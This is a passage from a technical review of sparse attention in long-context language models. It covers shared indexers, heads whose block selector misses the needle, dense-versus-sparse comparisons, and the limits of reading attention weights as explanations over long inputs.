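The indexer still has to score every earlier token for each new one. Zan and colleagues found that it took up 61% of an attention layer's running time at 128,000 tokens and 90% at about a million. Developers therefore want several layers to share one selection, which only works if those layers need similar tokens.

Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IndexCache*, report that neighbouring layers of a 30-billion-parameter model share 70% to 100% of their selected tokens. Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-layer Indexer*, found much less overlap in larger models. They measured overlap as the number of tokens selected by both layers divided by the number selected by either, and got about 0.42 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.26 for GLM-5. If both layers select the same number of tokens, those values mean that they share 59% and 41% of them. These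 figures don't support their statement that adjacent layers select nearly the same tokens.

Overlap also depends on input length. Two random selections of 2,048 tokens would share 25% of their tokens in an input of 8,192 tokens, but only 1.6% in one of 131,072. The measurements from DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 cover 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, so at the longer lengths the overlap is far above chance.

Bai and colleagues also ran an intervention. Without retraining the 30-billion-parameter model, they removed the indexer from some layers and made those layers use the selection of the nearest earlier layer that still had one. They either spaced the remaining indexers evenly or searched for the arrangement that harmed text prediction least:

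| Layers with their own indexer | Long-context average, evenly spaced | Long-context average, searched | General and reasoning average, evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.2 | 50.2 | 74.6 |
| Half | 47.4 | 50.3 | 74.3 |
| A quarter | 43.0 | 49.9 | 73.8 |
| An eighth | 35.3 | 46.1 | 70.0 |

This is causal evidence that many layers can work with another layer's selection, while a few need their own. Those few were mostly early layers or layers at transitions between groups of similar layers. Benchmark averages can still hide damage to individual heads. The sensitivity is also specific to a particular checkpoint, because it disappeared when Bai and colleagues trained the model to share selections. With evenly spaced indexers in a quarter of the layers, the retrained model scored 50.6, compared with 51.0 for a model trained the same way with all its indexers.

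In that training, each remaining indexer learns to match the attention of all the layers it serves. Bai and colleagues prove that this has the same gradient as matching the average of those layers' attention, so a single head has even less influence on the target. If four layers of 128 heads share a selection, an indexer that ranks tokens exactly as the target does could still exclude a token with up to 25% of one head's attention weight, compared with 6.2% for a single layer.

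An analyst has to record which layer produced each selection. GLM-5.2 runs the indexer in one layer out of four, according to Dilbaz and colleagues. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes layers that share an earlier layer's indexer keys but score them with their own indexer queries. In the upper half of that model, later indexers search only the candidates that an earlier indexer picked. If the needle isn't among those candidates, none of the later indexers can select it, however well it matches their queries.

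The selection can also change when the model is deployed. For very long inputs, LongCat's developers first shortlist 1,024 pages of 128 tokens, using averaged indexer keys. At a million tokens, this leaves about seven eighths of the text without individual scores. They use this shortcut only at inference, so a selection map made without it may include tokens that the deployed model can't select. *AttentionIndex* measures such shortcuts by recall, the share of the full top-k selection that they recover. As with coverage, the average can be high even when one token that matters is lost, so the analyst should also check whether the deployed selection includes the needle.

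## Testing whether head roles survive the move to sparse attention

A retrieval head identified with dense attention can stop retrieving under sparse attention because training changed the head or because the selector leaves out the token it would have attended to. Running the same weights with the selector on and off helps separate these causes. In *Lost in a Few Heads*, Zhang and Chen (2026) did this with several selectors and traced the lost accuracy to particular heads.

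Most of the experiments use 8-billion-parameter models from the MiniCPM4 family, which select blocks of input with InfLLM-V2. This selector divides the input into blocks of 64 tokens, averages the keys over overlapping windows of 32 tokens, and scores each block by its best window. Each KV head has its own selection, which its 16 query heads share. The selection always includes 34 blocks, mostly recent ones, and leaves 62 slots for others. A token can therefore attend to 6,144 tokens, about 9% of a 64,000-token input.

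The main test is the hardest multi-key task in RULER. Every line of the input links a random key to a random value, and the model must return the value for one key, so the irrelevant lines all look like the target line. At 64,000 tokens, MiniCPM4.1-8B scored 97.1% with dense attention but 54.1% with its sparse-attention selector.

### Separating a poor ranking from a small budget

The selector could miss the needle because it has too few slots or because it ranks the blocks badly. To find out, Zhang and Chen kept the number of slots but ranked the blocks by the attention they would really receive. For a block $b$ and the query heads $h$ that share a KV head, this exact mass is

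$$M_b = \sum_{h}\sum_{j\in b}\alpha^h_{t,j}$$

Computing this ranking requires the dense attention weights, so it saves no work and is useful only for diagnosis. With the ranking applied at the question and answer tokens, MiniCPM4.1-8B scored 97.5% at 64,000 tokens. The budget was large enough, but the selector had ranked the needle's block too low.

Using the exact ranking only while the model wrote its answer gave 80.0%. An analyst who records selections only at the answer tokens would therefore miss the part of the failure that happens while the model reads the question.

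The budget matters more on inputs beyond a model's normal range. At 64,000 tokens, twice the normal range of InfLLM-V2-8B, the exact ranking raised the model's score from 16.0% to 69.0%, still short of the 82.5% reached with dense attention.

### Scoring heads by what their selection costs

To find the heads responsible, Zhang and Chen ran a calibration probe (a set of test prompts and measurements, not a trained classifier). They fed the model the correct answer one token at a time, so that every run predicted the same tokens, and took two measurements for each KV head $u$.

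The forfeited attention measures how much attention to the needle the head loses:

$$F_u = (r_u^{\text{exact}} - r_u^{\text{selector}})\,m_u$$

Here $r_u$ is the share of answer tokens at which a selection includes the needle's block, and $m_u$ is the average weight the head would give the block under dense attention. If the exact ranking keeps the block 90% of the time, the selector keeps it 20% of the time, and $m_u$ is 0.3, the head loses $(0.9 - 0.2) \times 0.3 = 0.21$ in attention weight.

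The fix gain measures how much the head's selection matters for the answer. A gate $g_u$ blends the head's sparse output with its dense output:

$$o_u(g_u) = o_u^{\text{sparse}} + g_u\,(o_u^{\text{dense}} - o_u^{\text{sparse}})$$

Zhang and Chen move the gates of all heads together from 0 to 1 and add up the effect of each gate along the way. If $A_x$ is the log-probability of the correct answer to prompt $x$, and there are $n$ prompts, the fix gain is

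$$\Gamma_u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x\left|\int_0^1 \frac{\partial A_x}{\partial g_u}\bigg|_{\text{all gates}=\beta} d\beta\right|$$

They approximate the integral with 16 steps. Attribution patching uses only the gradient at the start, so it can misestimate the importance of a head that matters only once other heads work properly.

The method still can't follow gradients through the selection, because it recomputes the selections at each step but treats them as fixed when it takes the gradient. If no selection changed during these steps, the heads' signed effects would add up to the whole difference between sparse and dense attention. In eight models with other selectors, the effects added up to 61% to 89% of that difference.

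A high fix gain also doesn't mean that dense attention in that head helps on average, because the formula takes the absolute value for each prompt. One of the most important heads in InfLLM-V2-8B moved the answer strongly in both directions. In a simpler version of the formula that used only the starting gradient, this head ranked last of 64 by its signed average and second by its absolute average.

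The final step therefore tests the heads directly. Zhang and Chen start with a threshold at the highest fix gain and repeatedly divide it by $\sqrt{2}$. At each threshold, they give dense attention to every head whose fix gain is above it. They stop when this closes 90% of the gap between sparse and dense accuracy on the calibration prompts.

### Three heads carry the loss in the MiniCPM4 family

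In InfLLM-V2-8B, both measurements picked out the first KV head in layers 9, 16 and 22. The fix gain ranked the same three first in three related models, including MiniCPM4.1-8B, and the simpler version did so in a fourth. Accuracy on new prompts confirmed the choice:

| Attention | InfLLM-V2-8B, 32,000 tokens | MiniCPM4.1-8B, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal selector in every head | 63.1% | 54.1% |
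| Exact ranking in the three heads | 94.7% | 96.9% |
| Dense attention in the three heads | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| Dense attention in the other 61 heads | 65.2% | 61.8% |
| Dense attention in every head | 97.8% | 97.1% |

The fourth row is the most convincing control, because dense attention in 61 heads helped far less than in three. Zhang and Chen also gave dense attention to one head of InfLLM-V2-8B at a time. The three heads raised accuracy by 15.5, 23.0 and 17.0 points, and no other head raised it by more than 2.

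Zhang and Chen call these blind heads because they attend to the needle whenever the selector includes its block, but the selector often leaves it out. However, this compares one set of weights run in two ways, so it doesn't establish that the heads had the same role before the developers trained the model for sparse attention.

The three heads are KV heads, so they represent 48 of the model's 1,024 query heads, although in layers 9 and 16 only a few query heads in each group attend much to the needle. The threshold rule would have kept between two and four KV heads, depending on the checkpoint. All the checkpoints descend from the same model, so finding the same heads in each is not independent replication.

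### Why averaging the keys hides the needle

Zhang and Chen explain the failure with a model of two blocks. One block contains a needle whose attention score is $\Delta$ higher than that of every other token in the block. In the competing block, every token scores $\delta$ higher than those other tokens. If blocks have $L$ tokens, the needle's block has more attention mass when

$$\Delta > \ln\!\big(1 + L(e^{\delta}-1)\big)$$

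A selector that averages keys also averages their scores. In a window of $w$ tokens, the needle raises the average by only $\Delta/w$, so the competing block ranks higher whenever $\Delta < w\delta$.

With blocks of $L = 64$ tokens, windows of 32 and $\delta = 0.5$, ranking blocks by exact mass puts the needle's block first if the needle's lead $\Delta$ is above about 3.75, while ranking them by averaged keys puts it second until the lead reaches 16. Zhang and Chen also give a simpler condition, $\Delta > \delta + \ln L$, which guarantees that exact mass ranks the block first when the lead is above about 4.7.

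The selector has 62 free slots, so it drops the needle's block only if at least 62 other blocks rank higher. This can easily happen when every line looks like the needle, but it's unlikely when the rest of the text is irrelevant.

Measurements from InfLLM-V2-8B fit this explanation. The second and third columns give median attention scores before the softmax, for the query head in each group that attends most to the needle:

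| KV head | Needle's lead over the rest of its block | Rest of the block compared with a typical window | How often the selector keeps the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, blind | 21.4 | −0.6 | 19% |
| Layer 16, blind | 21.6 | −0.1 | 24% |
| Layer 22, blind | 28.2 | 3.8 | 73% |
| Layer 26, not blind | 18.4 | 11.7 | 98% |

In layer 9, the needle's lead of 21.4 adds only about 0.67 to the average of a 32-token window. This roughly cancels the low score of the surrounding tokens, so the window looks ordinary. The head in layer 26 doesn't have this problem because the tokens around the needle also score highly.

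Zhang and Chen tested the explanation by storing a rough four-bit copy of every key in the three heads, which kept the tokens separate but reduced numerical precision, and ranking blocks with those copies. With the normal budget, accuracy rose to 94.7% in InfLLM-V2-8B at 32,000 tokens and 97.5% in MiniCPM4.1-8B at 64,000. Averaged keys, used in the same heads with the same ranking method, did worse than the normal selector. Averaging accounts for most of the misses in the blind heads. The rest occur because competing blocks outrank the needle's block.

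### A list of retrieval heads does not show where selection fails

Ranking heads by Wu and colleagues' retrieval score gives a different list. The top three heads in InfLLM-V2-8B included the blind head in layer 22 but not those in layers 9 and 16. On one set of prompts, ranking blocks with four-bit keys in these top three heads raised accuracy from 65.5% to 81.0%, while doing the same in the three blind heads raised it to 98.0%. The retrieval score is high for heads that copy the needle successfully, including heads whose selector already finds it.

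Some scores designed for dense models do better. The echo score from RazorAttention, a cache-saving method, ranked all three blind heads highest in this model. But there was no clear gap between their scores and the next heads' scores, so the echo score alone would not have shown where to set the cutoff.

The calibration text also affects which heads are identified. With one needle among repeated filler sentences, measuring forfeited attention identified no heads. With essays as the irrelevant text, it identified heads in layers 3, 6 and 9, but repairing those raised accuracy only to 82.0%. Prompts made from key-value data outside RULER identified the same three heads as the original task. A standard needle test can therefore miss a serious selection failure, so analysts should include many competing passages that resemble the needle.

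### The number of affected heads depends on the selector

Zhang and Chen then applied the same threshold rule to other selectors. SeerAttention-R adds a trained selector to a frozen model, so its heads are those of the original dense model. DashAttention lets the number of selected blocks vary with the query. The MoBA models are versions of Qwen3 released with Elastic Attention, a method that adjusts sparsity while the model runs.

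| Model and selector | Heads above the threshold | Normal selector | Dense attention in those heads | Dense attention in as many random heads | Dense attention in every head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SeerAttention-R | 18 of 288 | 29.8% | 97.7% | 31.4% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, SeerAttention-R | 5 of 320 | 54.5% | 96.9% | 54.6% | 99.7% |
| NSA-8B, Native Sparse Attention | 4 of 64 | 14.1% | 95.2% | 13.5% | 98.1% |
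| Dash-8B, DashAttention | 13 of 64 | 66.6% | 98.0% | 91.0% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, MoBA | 513 of 1,152 | 21.1% | 89.6% | 50.5% | 94.4% |

The first row shows most clearly why reusing a list of heads is risky. After the selector is added to Qwen3-8B, a correct list of head roles still describes every head, but the model's accuracy falls from 98.7% to 29.8%.

The evidence that a small group of heads is responsible is good for SeerAttention-R and NSA, because random heads had no effect. It is weaker for DashAttention, where 13 random heads closed about three quarters of the gap. A random choice of 13 out of 64 heads has about a 50% chance of including at least one of the three blind heads. These three are the top three heads in Dash-8B and are among the four in NSA-8B. Both models were further trained from MiniCPM4-8B, so which heads are blind seems to depend partly on the original model and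 not only on the selector.

In MoBA, the loss is spread over almost half of the heads. The figures in that row are not directly comparable with the others, because they count query heads instead of KV heads and come from a test with a single needle. The MoBA models could barely do the multi-key task even with dense attention. The number of heads also depends on how much of the gap must be closed. If the threshold were 80% instead of 90%, the MoBA version of Qwen3-8B would need 323 heads and the SeerAttention-R version 11, while NSA-8B would still need four.

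Heads chosen on the artificial task also helped Qwen3-8B on OpenAI's MRCR benchmark, where the model has to find one of several similar pieces of text in a long conversation. Using dense attention in the 18 chosen heads raised its score from 29.2 to 33.2, compared with 36.0 for dense attention everywhere. In Qwen3-14B, where the selector lowered the score by only 2.5 points, using dense attention in the five chosen heads recovered none of the loss.

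### Token-level selectors pass the same test

DeepSeek-V3.2 and LongCat-Flash-Lite-Sparse score each token separately, so they don't average keys, which could make a needle harder to find. On the multi-key task, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 100% at 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. With every token selected, the same weights scored 100%, 100% and 98%. LongCat scored 99.4% at 32,000 tokens and 99.3% at 64,000, within 0.1 points of its results with every token selected.

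These results fit the explanation, but they cover one task on which both models score close to the maximum. Zhang and Chen add that no head can be blind in these models because all heads in a layer share one selection. One head therefore can't receive the needle while another in the same layer misses it. But the shared selection could still drop a token that only one head needs, and a test with a single exact match may not reveal that problem.

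The results also don't settle what happens in DeepSeek-V4, whose selector chooses among entries that each merge several tokens.

### Restoring a head can harm another task

Dense attention in the three blind heads made InfLLM-V2-8B worse at finding the most common words in a 32,000-token input. Its score fell from 45.5% to 33.9%, even though dense attention in every head raised it to 51.6%. Accuracy on PopQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 41.2% to 38.0%.

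Zhang and Chen suggest that the usual selection may give a head a better summary when the answer depends on many tokens. The later layers may also have adapted to that summary, which would explain why changing three heads does harm while changing all of them helps. They did not test this second possibility.

The common-word task did depend on a different set of heads. The top 16 heads by forfeited attention on that task's own prompts included the three blind heads. Using the four-bit keys in all 16 while the model wrote its answer raised the common-word score to 51.4%. An analyst who describes a head as impaired by its selector should therefore name the task, and should check other tasks before recommending a repair.

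### Some sparse models have no reliable dense reference

All these comparisons use dense attention as the reference, but dense attention doesn't always outperform sparse attention. On RULER's variable-tracking task at 64,000 tokens, MiniCPM4.1-8B scored 74.4% with its selector and 46.9% with dense attention.

Other models have no real dense mode. Native Sparse Attention (NSA) combines three branches, and NSA-8B has no setting that replaces them with ordinary attention. Zhang and Chen used a run that selected every block as a substitute for dense attention. Shen, Lu and colleagues (2026) left NSA out of their full-attention tests in *SSA*, noting that its several components make it hard to switch back to full attention.

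A model can also support dense attention without having learned to use it. Shen and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on inputs of 8,000 tokens and then 32,000. Their MoBA model found 73.2% of needles at 8,000 tokens with dense attention, and 27.6% when each token could attend to only 256 others. At 16,000 tokens, it did worse with dense attention, finding 5.4% compared with 12.4% with sparse attention.

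A model trained only with sparse attention may get little training in ignoring irrelevant tokens, because the selector removes most of them before the softmax. A retrieval head in such a model could fail in the dense run and work in the sparse one. The analyst would then be wrong to treat the dense run as the head's true behaviour.

The analyst also needs to adjust the attention weights before comparing the two runs. When the selector drops tokens, the softmax redistributes their weight over the remaining ones, just as it does when an analyst blocks a sink. A head can therefore look more focused even though its queries and keys are the same. To correct for this, the analyst can divide the needle's dense weight by the total dense weight on the selected tokens, then compare the result with the needle's sparse weight.

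SSA trains a model to use both dense and sparse attention. Each training step uses one of the two, chosen at random, and an extra loss pulls their outputs towards each other in every layer. After training on longer inputs, the model found every needle at 8,000 tokens with dense attention and 34.8% of them with sparse attention limited to 256 tokens. A model trained only with dense attention also found every needle in dense mode, but only 11.8% with the 256-token limit.

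SSA training makes attention more concentrated and could therefore change what individual heads do, but Shen and colleagues did not examine this. Retrieval with dense attention also got worse on longer inputs. At 32,000 tokens, the SSA model found 70.6% of needles with dense attention, while the model trained only with dense attention found 93.2%. A list of heads from an ordinary model would need retesting after SSA training, even if the retrieval score on shorter inputs had not changed.

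### Conversions that keep the retrieval heads

A developer can also use head roles to decide where to make attention sparse. In *Full Attention Strikes Back*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) use RTPurbo to convert dense models to sparse attention. They insert the same passage at the start and end of a long document and measure how strongly each query head attends from the second copy to the first. They classify the top 15% as retrieval heads, which keep access to the whole input. The other heads can attend only to the latest 8,192 tokens and four initial tokens, which serve as attention sinks.

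The retrieval heads use dense attention while the model reads the prompt. While the model generates text, a small selector compares 16-dimensional versions of the queries and keys and keeps enough tokens to cover 90% of the estimated attention mass. Zhou and colleagues train this selector first, then train the whole model for about 600 steps to reproduce the original model's predictions.

On RULER at 64,000 tokens, the converted Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B averaged 85.5%, compared with 86.2% for the original. RazorAttention, with the same share of retrieval heads and no training, scored 85.1%. This is good evidence that most heads in this model can lose distant tokens with little effect on these tasks. It also means that the choice of heads, rather than the extra training, explains most of the preserved accuracy.

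Retrieval accuracy also depends on how many tokens each retrieval head can read. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the variable budget with a fixed 4,096 tokens, accuracy on the multi-key tasks fell from 98.6% to 50.7%. Selecting individual tokens therefore does not guarantee good retrieval. DeepSeek-V3.2 does well on a similar task with only 2,048 tokens, possibly because its selector had far more training, but the models differ in too many ways to be sure.

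Zhou and colleagues consider one document enough for choosing the heads, because they found that the heads' behaviour depends little on the input. This is hard to reconcile with Lin and colleagues' finding that the active retrieval heads change from one generated token to the next. The repeated passage also favours induction heads, so an analyst should test a converted model with questions that don't repeat the needle's wording.

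### Similar accuracy can hide a change in what the model uses

A sparse model could match a dense model's average accuracy while relying on different parts of the input. *Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looked for this difference in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

One experiment kept the prompt fixed, forced the selection to include either the evidence for the correct answer or misleading evidence, and compared the log-probabilities of the wrong and correct answers. In 13 of 16 combinations of model, task and sparsity, the misleading selection clearly favoured the wrong answer, by 0.02 to 2.08. The other three showed no clear difference. This is causal evidence that the selected blocks affect the answer, but it doesn't show that a selector's normal choices make a model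 easier to mislead than dense attention would.

For that comparison, Ren and colleagues added three short passages to each prompt, one with the correct label, one with a wrong label and one with only filler. They measured how strongly the wrong label pulled the answer towards it under sparse attention, and subtracted the effect under dense attention. For Qwen3-8B on a key-value task, the wrong label had less influence under sparse attention when the selector dropped a quarter of the blocks (a difference of −0.31), but more when it dropped three quarters (+0.93). For Llama-3.1-8B, it had less influence under sparse attention at every setting.

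Ren and colleagues preregistered three tests that pooled the models and tasks, and none found an overall effect. They argue that positive and negative effects cancelled out, and that benchmark averages can hide changes in the same way. The unpooled results make this plausible, but effects that cancel across models don't show that any one model's accuracy stayed the same.

Another problem with the subtraction is that the forced selection in the sparse runs included the wrong label and excluded the correct one, while the model could attend to both in the dense runs. Part of the difference may therefore come from the missing correct label. A cleaner test would keep both passages in the selection and replace only the wrong label with filler, in both the sparse and dense runs.

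## Using attention weights as explanations over very long inputs

On long inputs, it is risky to treat attention weights as an explanation, as people often do when they say "the model gave this answer because it attended to that passage". The weight on a passage also depends on how many other tokens compete with it.

### How much weight a matching token keeps

Suppose the needle is a single token that scores $D$ points above $n$ other tokens, which all have the same score. Subtracting that common score from every token doesn't change the softmax, so the needle contributes $e^D$ to the denominator and each of the others contributes 1. The needle's weight is

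$$\alpha = \frac{e^D}{e^D + n}$$

The needle's score must exceed the other tokens' scores by $\ln n$ for it to keep half of the attention weight. That gap is 8.3 points among 4,096 tokens and 13.8 among a million.

The weight alone doesn't show how much of the head's output comes from the needle, because that also depends on what the other tokens add. The table assumes that $D = 10$ and that every token's value vector has length 1 after multiplication by the output matrix. The last two columns give the combined length of all the other tokens' contributions.

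| Competing tokens | Needle's weight | Others, if their vectors point in random directions | Others, if their vectors all point the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.84 | 0.002 | 0.16 |
| 131,072 | 0.14 | 0.002 | 0.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.98 |
| 2,047, after a selector drops the rest | 0.91 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

At a million tokens, a needle with an attention weight of 0.02 can contribute about 22 times as much to the head's output as all the other tokens together, or they can contribute 45 times as much as the needle. Even a weight of 0.84 doesn't prove that the answer depends on the needle, since later layers may not use the head's output.

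The last row shows how a selector redistributes attention weight. For a full input of 131,072 tokens, the selector raises the needle's weight from 0.14 to 0.91, although the query and key are the same.

Real competing tokens have different scores, and the high-scoring ones take a disproportionate share of the attention weight. If their scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the effect is the same as having 7.4 times as many competitors, all at the average score. At 131,072 tokens, a needle 10 points above that average would then get a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.14.

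### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were debating whether attention weights explain predictions before long inputs became common. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether the weights are faithful, meaning that they identify the inputs responsible for a prediction. In most of their models, a recurrent network turned each word into a vector, and a single attention layer averaged those vectors for a classifier. The average text length ranged from 8 to about 2,200 tokens across their datasets.

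Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither held consistently. For one negative film review, the model attended mainly to "waste", but they found weights that favoured other words, such as "was", and gave the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with other importance measures but not the argument from alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text without showing that any trained model would attend that way. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

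| Test | Result | What it established |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and Wallace compared the weights with gradients | On classification tasks, rank correlations of 0.08 to 0.47 with a recurrent network, and 0.65 to 0.81 when the model processed each word separately | The weights are a poor guide to important words once each vector contains information about its neighbours |
| They shuffled the weights or searched for different ones | The prediction often barely changed | The prediction doesn't require those particular weights |
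| Wiegreffe and Pinter gave every word equal weight | The F1 score fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on news topics and from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes records | Some of the tasks hardly need attention, so they can't settle the question |
| They retrained the model with different random seeds | The weights varied widely on records without diabetes | Some of the variation comes from training |
| They used the weights in a simpler model that sees each word alone | On film reviews, F1 was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with adversarial ones | The original weights contain useful information about which words matter |
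| They trained whole models to predict the same but attend differently | They succeeded on all four datasets, though the weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's | Alternative weights exist even under a stricter test |

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention weights can support a plausible explanation, but that the adversarial models they trained should deter anyone looking for the one faithful explanation, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why anyone who wants the importance of each input should prefer attention to methods designed to measure it.

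These experiments used one attention layer. In a transformer with dozens of layers, each token's vector can contain information from much of the earlier text, so the problem that Jain and Wallace found with recurrent networks is probably worse.

### What changes with length

Longer inputs make it much easier to find alternative attention weights that give the same output. If a head's value vectors have 128 numbers, keeping its output fixed puts at most 128 constraints on the weights, and making them sum to 1 adds one more. With a million tokens, at least 999,871 independent changes to the weights leave the output unchanged. Alternatives therefore always exist on long inputs, so their existence can't show whether the weights the model actually uses are informative.

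Small weights can also add up. A 200-token passage with a weight of 0.0005 on each token has 10% of the attention mass, five times as much as a single token with a weight of 0.02. A list of the tokens with the highest weights would show the single token and omit the passage.

A token with a low attention weight can also contribute a lot to the output if its value vector is large. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a value vector of length 20 with a weight of 0.1, which contributes twice as much as a vector of length 1 with a weight of 1.

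Measured differences in vector length are usually smaller. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the lengths of transformed value vectors in BERT, an early transformer, on passages of up to 128 tokens. The lengths typically varied by about 22% around a head's average, although in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Separator tokens, commas and full stops behaved like attention sinks, and frequent words tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones. A long value vector can therefore offset some dilution, but probably not the 39-fold fall in the needle's weight between 4,096 and a million tokens.

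#### Does sparse attention explain more?

*The Explanation Game* (2020) argues that attention with exact zeros favours faithful explanations because the selection is part of the model's computation. This holds for a token's direct effect on the head, but a token with zero weight can still affect the head through other tokens that have already taken in its information.

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) used three text classification tasks to test whether sparse attention is easier to interpret. They found only a weak relationship between each input token and the internal vector at the same position, and no other plausible way to map sparse weights to a small set of influential inputs. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) reports that the sparse weights also agreed less with other importance measures than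 ordinary weights did. The models tested were much smaller than current ones and had no separate selector, but the results are a good reason not to treat a sparser attention plot as a more faithful one.

### Why softmax weights flatten as inputs grow

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that dilution eventually affects every softmax head that can attend to the whole input. If a head's highest and lowest scores differ by $\delta$, each of the $n$ tokens contributes at least $e^{-\delta}$ times as much to the denominator as the top token does. No token's weight can therefore exceed

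$$\alpha_{\max} \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

A transformer has a finite vocabulary, and its layers keep the vectors within fixed limits, so $\delta$ stays bounded as the input gets longer. Even the largest attention weight therefore approaches zero as the number of tokens grows.

One demonstration of the effect used a small model with one attention head, trained to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384.

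The input length at which this matters differs greatly between heads, and the proof doesn't give it. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, $\delta$ averaged 5.8 in Gemma 7B. A head with that spread couldn't give any token more than about 0.3% of its weight at 131,072 tokens. The largest spread was 32.7, and at that value the limit has no effect until the input exceeds 100 trillion tokens.

In a retrieval head, the needle may score far above the other tokens. In one of the blind heads that Zhang and Chen studied, it scored 21.4 points above the rest of its block. With the same lead over a million other tokens with equal scores, the needle would keep more than 99.9% of the attention weight. An analyst should therefore measure the lead in the head under study before attributing a failure to dilution.

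### Scaling the scores with length

Developers can counteract dilution by changing how scores become weights. Veličković and colleagues divided the scores by a temperature and lowered the temperature when the head spread its attention widely. Without retraining, this only raised accuracy on sets of 1,024 items from 53.8% to 57.7%. Gemma 2B improved on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks when they also used the method during fine-tuning. The temperature changes with the input, so an analyst who compares weights between inputs has to record it.

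LogN scaling, also known as Scalable-Softmax, multiplies every score by $c \log N$, where $N$ is the input length and $c$ is a learned number. *Scale-invariant attention* (Anson, Wang and Aitchison, 2025) cites Llama 4 as one example of its use. Suppose the needle's scaled score is 10 higher than the other tokens' scores at 4,096 tokens. This lead grows to 14.2 at 131,072 tokens and 16.6 at a million, so the needle's attention weight rises from 0.84 to 0.92 and 0.94, although the query and key match as well as before. Dividing the scores by the multiplier allows the match to be compared across lengths.

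Anson and colleagues object that LogN scaling treats nearby and distant tokens alike, so the latest 100 tokens still lose attention quickly as the input grows. Their alternative depends on the distance $\Delta$ between the two tokens. It replaces a score $s$ with $a_\Delta s + m_\Delta$, where

$$a_\Delta^2 = 1 + 2\ln\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{10} + 1\right), \qquad m_\Delta = 1 - a_\Delta^2$$

Distant tokens receive a large penalty, but differences between their scores affect their weights more. A score 2 points higher gives about 9 times the weight among adjacent tokens and about 6,700 times the weight among tokens 100,000 positions back. Equal weights at different distances therefore imply different original scores.

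They trained models of 162 million parameters on 4,000-token inputs and tested them on longer ones. For the needle test, they first fine-tuned the models on needles at 4,000 tokens. Three of the models below use p-RoPE, a version of RoPE without the slowest rotations, while ALiBi subtracts a penalty proportional to distance:

| Method | Loss at 4,000 tokens | Loss at 64,000 tokens | Needles found at 64,000 tokens |
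|---|---|---|---|
| p-RoPE alone | 3.260 | 5.735 | 0% |
| p-RoPE with LogN scaling | 3.256 | 3.317 | 93.9% |
| p-RoPE with scale-invariant attention | 3.244 | 3.247 | 96.9% |
| ALiBi | 3.281 | 3.270 | 0.3% |

This is good evidence that scaling the scores helps small models on inputs longer than those in training. Anson and colleagues didn't test models above 304 million parameters.

### Replacing softmax with a function that gives exact zeros

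Sparsemax subtracts a threshold from every score, sets negative results to zero, and chooses the threshold so that the weights sum to 1. For scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, the threshold is 1.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Adding a million more tokens with a score of 0 does not change these weights, whereas softmax would give the added tokens almost all the weight.

Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, studied α-entmax, a family of functions that ranges from softmax to sparsemax and beyond. Because a fixed setting can discard too many tokens on long inputs, they had each head learn a scaling factor that depends on input length. Their model reached 95.3% accuracy on an artificial recall task at 65,000 tokens after training on sequences of 64 tokens. They also report better retrieval than softmax in small language models at eight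 times the training length.

A weight of zero can still mislead, because the threshold depends on the other tokens' scores. If we add two decoys that each score 3 to the example above, the threshold rises to 2.5 and the weight of the token that scores 2 drops from 0.75 to zero. The analyst should therefore record each important token's weight and how far its score is above or below the threshold.

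### Where distant attention goes in prose

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend while the model reads novels. The measurements cover 102,400 query positions in passages of 2,048 tokens, so "distant" here means only 65 or more tokens back. Attention sinks held 60% of the attention mass. The rest was divided like this:

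| Where the attention falls | Share of non-sink mass |
|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% |
| Distant content words | 18.4% |
| Distant function words, such as articles, and punctuation | 17.3% |
| Classic induction targets | 1.7% |
| Other induction and copying targets | 4.2% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, quotation marks and similar | 5.8% |

Induction heads therefore account for very little of the attention in ordinary prose, though they could still have a large effect on predictions. To test what the distant attention contributes, Oskin took the 16 heads that read distant content words best and predicted that the model would repeat whatever followed the current token at the earlier place they attended to. Adding this rule to a simple word-based predictor raised its agreement with the model by about 1.6 percentage points. Applying the same rule to the heads that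 attend most to distant function words added at most 0.14 points, less than rules that used no attention.

Oskin concludes that distant function words receive attention without giving the query any information, much as sinks do. The evidence for this is incomplete, because the rule detects only copying of the next word. A head could instead be reading a summary that an earlier head, like Bick and colleagues' Gather head, stored at a line break. Oskin did not ablate any heads, so some of this attention may matter.

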